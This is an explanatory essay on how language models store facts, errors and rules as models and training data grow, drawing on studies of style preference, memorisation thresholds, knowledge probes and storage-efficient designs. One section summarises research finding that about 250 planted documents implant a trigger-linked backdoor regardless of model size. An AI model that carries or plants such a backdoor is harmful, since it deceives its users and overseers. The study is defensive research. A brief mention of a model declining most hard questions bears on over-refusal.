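The signal in these networks does not depend on how a statement is written. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a language model groups writers into personas based on features they share. A truthful persona might cover encyclopedias, textbooks and scientific papers. The model can then predict how such a writer would answer a question that none of them discussed in the training text. The researchers report evidence for this from language models and artificial data.

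Suppose two careless pages give a year as 1815 and one careful page gives it as 1851. A model that has learned to recognise both kinds of writer can store both years and link each to a style of writing. It still matches frequencies, but separately for careful and careless prose. A question in the style of a reference work would then tend to produce the answer 1851, even though the wrong year appears on more pages.

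In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects what a model retains when texts conflict. They wrote biographies of 1,000 invented people, with one set of details in one style and a contradictory set in another, and trained Llama 2 7B further on both. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two versions in short test sentences. Each version appeared equally often in training, so a model with no preference would favour each one half the time.

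| Style favoured | Compared with | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Good spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. The preference for newspaper style over social media style also grew with model size within one family of models.

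To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues invented newspapers whose names meant nothing to the model. For some people, they added neutral biographies that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model then also favoured that group on other people, whose only two texts, one from each group, contradicted each other. The preference was stronger the more often the group had agreed with the majority elsewhere. Niche topics need this kind of help, since the model used what it had learned about sources on other topics to choose between evenly split texts.

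The model learned to favor styles that agreed with other texts, whether or not they were accurate. When neutral texts supported newspaper and novel styles equally, the original preference for newspapers disappeared, and when they supported novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. A model could therefore favor a tidy, formal page with the wrong year over a misspelled recollection by someone who was there when the station opened. The experiment further trained an existing model on artificial biographies, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is during ordinary training.

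Slocum and colleagues found less sensitivity to the source. Their models learned false claims about equally well whether the documents attributed them to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. These findings are compatible with the previous result, because Slocum and colleagues included no documents that contradicted the claims, and changing the institutions named in a document barely changes its style.

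Labels can also help a network store knowledge selectively. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their invented biographies with "junk" text that had little worth storing, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the network stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did with the same exposures and no junk. It stored a third of that no-junk amount with 300 exposures, and about three quarters with 1,000.

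Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage, much as one might put a website's name before its pages, raised the amount the network stored with 100 exposures from a twentieth of what it stored without junk to about half. The network learned from the passages alone that the token marked useful text. A website's name applies to all its pages, so what a network learns about the name from popular pages can help it retain obscure ones.

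However, "useful" in this experiment means worth storing, not necessarily true. Junk text takes up capacity whether or not it contradicts anything, and if a labelled website repeated a mistake, the model would store that mistake more reliably too.

### How few documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to change a model's behaviour. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents linking a trigger phrase to an abnormal response. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

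The experiment measured a planted behaviour, not a false belief. Little other text contains an unusual trigger phrase, whereas true accounts or general knowledge may contradict a false claim. Still, the experiment shows that a few hundred documents can affect a model even within a very large body of text, so a topic's small size does not by itself prevent a model from learning mistakes about it.

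This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that a fact's share of the text determines whether a network learns it. The difference may partly be because Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size and training text together. The planted documents' share fell about 22-fold between the smallest and largest models, while the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured would lower the share needed for learning about 35-fold. But this design cannot explain why the number of planted documents also mattered more than their share when model size stayed the same. A single trigger with one simple response may be much easier to learn than hundreds of thousands of separate biographies.

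### Topics covered from one side only

Sometimes texts are plentiful but not independent. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes such a case in the training data for a multilingual model. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses statements that contradict official accounts of certain subjects. The paper argues that text on those subjects tends to present a single state-endorsed view because the alternatives are illegal, not because writers have reached the same conclusion. The developers therefore filter Russian-language text by topic.

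Thousands of pages that repeat one official account are like the three hundred copies of one page about the station. They are also consistent and often formal, so they may pass reliability tests that work elsewhere. Filtering removes the false account, but a true one has to come from text in other languages or from general knowledge.

There is some evidence that models absorb such one-sided coverage during training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a study that found Chinese state-coordinated media in the training data of multilingual models. Further training on this material made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. But a model can become more favourable without acquiring false beliefs, and the result doesn't show how a model would answer a factual question that only state media had covered.

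A chatbot that repeats propaganda may also have just found it through a search. The false text is then in the model's prompt, while its parameters may hold nothing on the subject, or may even hold the correct answer. Experiments suggest that models treat false claims in a prompt differently from claims they were trained on. Sutradhar and Roger found that when the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source, and its internal activity still marked the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a claim only in a prompt often abandoned it when challenged, while models trained on it mostly kept to it.

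These prompts stated the claims outright, so they are only a rough stand-in for search results. Asking the same question with search turned off is a simple way to tell the two cases apart. If the model still gives the same false answer each time, it probably learned that answer in training.

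## How do the conditions change as models and training data grow?

The thresholds and break-even points so far apply to a model of one size and one body of text. Developers have made both far larger, and the two changes often have opposite effects. A larger model can store rarer facts, but it can also store more mistakes and has less need to replace a list with a rule. A larger body of text contains more of the varied questions that make a rule worthwhile, but it also adds obscure topics and errors about them.

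### Rarer facts and rarer mistakes

Under the threshold law of Gu and colleagues, a model ten times as large retains facts that are about 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one. If a fact must appear 1,000 times per trillion tokens for the smaller model to retain it, the larger model needs about 70 appearances by the measured exponent or 52 by the predicted one. The two estimates differ more as the size ratio grows. For a model a hundred times as large, the threshold falls about 200-fold with the measured exponent and about 370-fold with the predicted one.

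Both extrapolations assume that usable capacity grows in proportion to parameter count and that the larger model trains for long enough to fill it. They also assume that each fact keeps the same share of the text, and that learning the rest of the text doesn't help the model learn the facts. The loss on the rest of the text must also keep falling along the same power law, because that loss determines what a bit of capacity could achieve if it weren't used for facts. Gu and colleagues tested the exponent on small networks, and on real questions the slope differed between model families. We can therefore be much more confident that larger models keep rarer facts than that the factor is 14.

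How many more facts exceed a threshold 14 times lower depends on how steeply frequency falls with rank. In the biographies that Gu and colleagues used for this test, frequency fell in proportion to 1/rank^1.5, so the number of facts above the threshold would grow by a factor of 14^(1/1.5), or about 6. If frequency fell in proportion to 1/rank, the number would grow 14-fold. A model with ten times the capacity could store that many only if facts had previously filled a small part of it, so the law can't continue indefinitely for a 1/rank distribution.

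Models also store mistakes that appear in enough texts. In the earlier bridge example, fifteen texts gave the wrong opening year and five gave the right one, so a model with a threshold of ten texts stored only the wrong year. A model three times as large would have a threshold of just under three texts and would store both. This is an improvement, but a model that matches the frequencies in its training data would still give the wrong year three times the probability of the right one.

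### Estimating a model's size from what it recalls

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, estimates the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall. A model has to use parameters to store any fact that nothing else it has learned implies, so the number of such facts it can recall sets a lower limit on its size.

The test has 1,400 questions, such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted them into seven tiers using six models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over the tiers, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer.

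Across 93 openly released models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). Solving the fitted line for size gives the estimate

N = 10^((A − 0.24)/0.159)

where A is the score as a fraction, N is the number of parameters in billions, and 0.24 is the constant that Li's published estimates imply. A score of 56% gives about 100 billion parameters. An error of only five points in the score would double or halve that figure.

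The test's design probably accounts for much of the straight line. Li argues that the number of facts above a frequency threshold grows with the logarithm of the threshold's position, but under a power law it grows as a power of that position. A simpler explanation is that the tiers contain equal numbers of questions and the models that define them rise in size by large multiples, so each multiple makes roughly one more tier answerable. The 15.9 points are therefore a gain on this set of questions, not a share of all facts.

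The estimates for closed models have proved fragile. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they don't consider reliable either. Li replied that he and his AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised version estimates about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

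Another of Li's results has held up better. He compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no detectable improvement in recall of rare facts among models of the same size. At equal size, recall scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to +0.33. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at equal size. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the recall analysis on the first version's data, with separate adjustments for each developer and model family, and also found no improvement.

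Training sets grew a great deal in this period, so newer models should have done better if more text alone lowered the threshold for a model of fixed size. They did not, which fits the knapsack account, in which a fact's share of the text matters more than the number of times it appears.

The lack of improvement may have other causes. Newer models may abstain more, which this test scores as not knowing the answer. Li reports that Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor. Developers may also choose to use a model's capacity for reasoning rather than obscure facts. The result is also an average, and some Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored as well as a typical model three or four times their size, so the choice of training text and methods still makes a large difference.

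If closed models follow the same pattern, the rapid rise in AA-Omniscience scores came mainly from increases in model size. Nobody outside the companies can check this without knowing the models' sizes.

### Less need to economise

Suppose two networks are trained on the same texts, and one has much more spare capacity. The smaller one may have to learn a rule because it can't fit the list, while the larger one can learn either.

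Wurgaft and colleagues widened the middle layers of their small transformers and found that, with the same number of training tasks, wider networks behaved more like the memorising predictor. In the formula that weighs loss against complexity, the fitted exponent β fell exponentially with width, which reduced the penalty for storing the table of tasks.

A small change in β can have a large effect. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the memorising program takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one 1,000. With β = 0.5, the complexity penalty is (100 − 31.6) × 0.693, or about 47. With β = 0.4, as in the wider network, it is (39.8 − 15.8) × 0.693, or about 17. If the effective evidence again grows as the square root of training time, memorisation takes over about eight times sooner in the wider network.

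Another reason larger networks memorise is that size affects how fast they learn. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied this effect using division on a clock of p hours, where p is a prime number. (Dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b.) They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the possible problems, which is 6,328 problems when p is 113, and measured how many passes through the data a network needed to solve 99% of the other half. To measure memorisation separately, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large sets of problems with random answers.

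The time a network needed to memorise random answers depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of its capacity that those answers would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f) passes

A set that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 3,100 passes to memorise. In a network five times as large, the same set fills a tenth of the capacity and takes about 37 passes. Larger networks also generalised faster, but generalisation time fell less steeply than memorisation time over the sizes where the two crossed.

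The smallest networks that solved the division problems had slightly too little estimated capacity to memorise all the training answers. Somewhat larger networks had enough, but they still learned the rule without delay because learning it was faster than memorising. Networks memorised first and generalised later only above a certain size. Across ten primes, this threshold closely tracked the size at which memorising and learning the rule took equally long (the rank correlation was 0.988), though it was typically about a third smaller. Ten primes are a small sample, and the gap between the two sizes changed with the training settings.

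The larger networks still learned the rule eventually, so spare capacity only delayed it. Wurgaft and colleagues found a stronger effect, in which the table replaced the rule. The effects may differ because division has one exact rule that solves every training problem, whereas in the urn problem a table of the training urns predicts better than the general rule.

### Keeping the errors beside the truth

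Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, that larger networks can memorise longer lists of random answers to modular sums, which are in effect lists of random errors. Song and Ye found that larger networks also learn a list of a given length much faster. That speed could reduce any head start that a true rule has over scattered mistakes. Krestnikov's experiments showed no sign of this, and the share of truth rose with model size up to 86 million parameters. However, each solution in those experiments appeared only about twenty times.

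A model that predicts text can use both the Earth's true shape and a list of what believers in a flat Earth say, because each helps to predict different texts. A small model may have room only for the more useful of the two. As capacity grows, the model can add more misconceptions, together with clues about who holds them, and each addition shortens the code for the text. These additions make the model better at continuing texts whose writers are wrong, without making its account of the Earth less accurate.

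An early result seemed to show the downside of this. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They found that the largest models were generally the least truthful, and the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored roughly 60% on a multiple-choice version. Most of its advantage over GPT-3.5 came from further training with human feedback, not from the larger base model.

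Even the largest models can't memorise all their training text. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, could hold 5.8 trillion bits. With 30 trillion tokens of training text (an assumed figure), that is one bit for every five tokens, about a hundred times as much per token as in their example of an 8-billion-parameter model. Even a good model needs roughly two bits per token to record ordinary text, so the larger model would still need general rules for most of its text, but it would have plenty of room for errors that many people repeat.

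### More text, more topics

Adding text could in principle solve the problem of niche topics, since a topic with three pages now might later have thirty. How much it helps depends on which topics the new text covers. Suppose the number of texts per topic follows a power law, so that the topic at rank k has C/k texts. If C is a million, the most popular topic has a million texts, the thousandth has a thousand and the millionth has one. The table shows what happens when C grows tenfold.

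| | C = 1 million | C = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with at least 10 texts | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Topics with 1 to 9 texts | 900,000 | 9 million |
| Share of all texts that are on topics with 1 to 9 texts | 16% | 14% |

If the training data grows tenfold, each existing topic gets ten times as many texts. The village station goes from three pages to thirty, and if their writers worked independently, the right year will probably be the one given most often. But millions of new topics also appear with only a few texts each. There are then ten times as many poorly covered topics as before, and their share of the text hardly changes. This assumes that people never run out of new topics. If they did, further text would have to go to topics already covered.

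New texts about a topic may also leave out the fact in question. Li found that models correctly answered 73% of questions about the names of prominent institutions and places, but only 47% of questions about their founding years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. He suggests that most texts about a famous bridge mention its name but few give the year it opened. If so, a thousand new pages about the bridge might state the year only a handful of times, and many of those statements could be copies.

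For general rules, the variety of new text matters more than the amount. Suppose the text grows tenfold and the number of different sunset questions goes from 1,000 to 10,000, while their total share of the text stays the same. Each bit of capacity that the model uses for the astronomical rule still saves as much per prediction as before. But each answer in a stored list is now needed for a tenth as large a share of the text, so a bit used for the list saves only a tenth as much. The rule is therefore a better use of capacity than the list at 10,000 questions, though it was a worse one at 1,000.

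Repeating the old text ten times would leave the number of questions at 1,000, so the list would still be the better choice. Wurgaft and colleagues' networks also moved towards the table when they were trained for longer on the same urns. Gu and colleagues extended training at a low mixing ratio and found that repetition doesn't reliably help with rare facts either.

Rewording falls somewhere in between. Gu and colleagues note that developers often rephrase text dense with facts several times, because models have difficulty learning facts from a single pass. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that different wordings also help a model use a fact. But ten rewordings of a page that gives the wrong year for the station add no new evidence about the year.

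Song and Ye's experiment supports the idea that more examples of a task favour the rule. A larger prime means more division problems, which fill more of a network's capacity and take longer to memorise. From the times they measured on primes up to 139, they predicted that no network would consistently memorise first above a prime of about 168, which gives some 14,000 training problems. When they tested larger primes, the range of network sizes that consistently memorised first narrowed. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried memorised first in all ten runs. The predicted limit is only approximate, because it had five exceptions at smaller primes.

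Growth in varied text therefore offsets some of the effect of growth in models. If a model and the number of questions of a given kind both grow tenfold, a full list of answers would still take up the same fraction of the model's capacity. A model that grows faster than the variety of its text has more room for such lists. None of these experiments compared fresh and repeated text at the scale of today's largest models, so it isn't clear which effect is larger at that scale.

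### Designs that make storage cheaper

Making every part of a model larger also increases the computation it needs for each token, but some designs add capacity without adding much computation. In these designs, a fact still takes the same number of bits to store, but each bit requires less computation.

The most common of these designs is the mixture of experts. Some layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. One model might have 5.7 billion parameters in total and use only 568 million at a time. In Li's data, a model's total size predicted its recall of rare facts better (R² = 0.67) than the number of parameters it used per token (R² = 0.41), so the idle experts seem to hold facts. Extra computation helped much less. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the score by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs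 of models.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports that adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helps recall more than reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained families of such models with fixed amounts of computation. Performance on memorisation tasks kept improving as they added parameters, while reasoning did best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token also reasoned better. If a general world model depends on the kind of processing these reasoning tasks measure, adding experts increases a model's store of facts more reliably than it improves its world model.

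A lookup table has produced a different pattern. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a memory module from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Peking University. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens of the text into addresses in a large table, then adds the entries at those addresses to the network's internal activity. A gate reduces their contribution if they don't fit the rest of the passage. Because the addresses depend only on the text, the computer can fetch the entries in advance from ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than memory on the graphics processor. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the model down by less than 3%.

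Cheng and colleagues compared the table with experts, keeping total parameters and computation per token the same. The loss was lowest when they moved 20 to 25% of the idle parameters from the experts to the table. Moving nearly all of them gave a higher loss, because the table can't replace computation that depends on context. They then built a 27-billion-parameter model with the table and tested it against an equally large mixture of experts without it.

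| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | 3.4 |
| CMMLU | The same, in Chinese | 4.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science reasoning | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 3.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 2.4 |

Reasoning scores improved at least as much as knowledge scores on several of these tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which in an ordinary network have to piece together familiar names and phrases from separate tokens. The table does this instead, leaving more layers for other processing. More efficient storage can therefore help general processing as well as compete with it.

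However, the comparison is weak evidence about rare facts. MMLU covers textbook subjects. The table looks up entries using a few neighbouring tokens, so it can't easily store one answer to a question that people phrase in many ways. The model without the table also had plenty of storage in its experts, so there may have been less room to improve recall.

Retrieval goes further by leaving the facts outside the model. A search program finds relevant documents and adds passages from them to the prompt, so the model can use them to answer. Models with search tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which indicates that retrieval works well for rare facts. Li also cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts where a model's own memory fails.

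Adding search after training doesn't change what the network has already learned, including its errors. Search also can't find evidence that nobody has written down. For the village station, it returns the same three pages, and the model still needs general knowledge to pick the right one.

### The direction of each change

The evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others, and most of the controlled experiments used networks far smaller than current models.

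| Condition | How scale moves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A rule covers enough different contexts | More varied text helps. Repeating old text doesn't. | Strong on artificial tasks, untested in the largest models |
| The model has room for rare facts | Larger models keep rarer facts. More text at the same model size makes little difference. | Strong for the effect of model size, moderate for its rate and for the effect of text |
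| Limited capacity favours rules over lists | Larger models weaken this pressure. More varied text strengthens it. | Moderate, from small networks |
| Common errors don't take the place of the truth | Larger models can hold both, but still give the more common answer more probability. | Indirect, from the threshold law and frequency matching |
| Each topic has enough independent texts | Existing topics gain texts, while new obscure topics keep appearing. | Arithmetic that assumes a power law of topics |
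| Errors are harder to predict than the truth | Larger models learn random errors faster, and small experiments show no growing preference for truth over coherent errors. | Weak and mixed |
| Storage is cheap enough for arbitrary facts | Experts and retrieval both reduce its cost. | Strong for recall, mixed on whether reasoning gains less |
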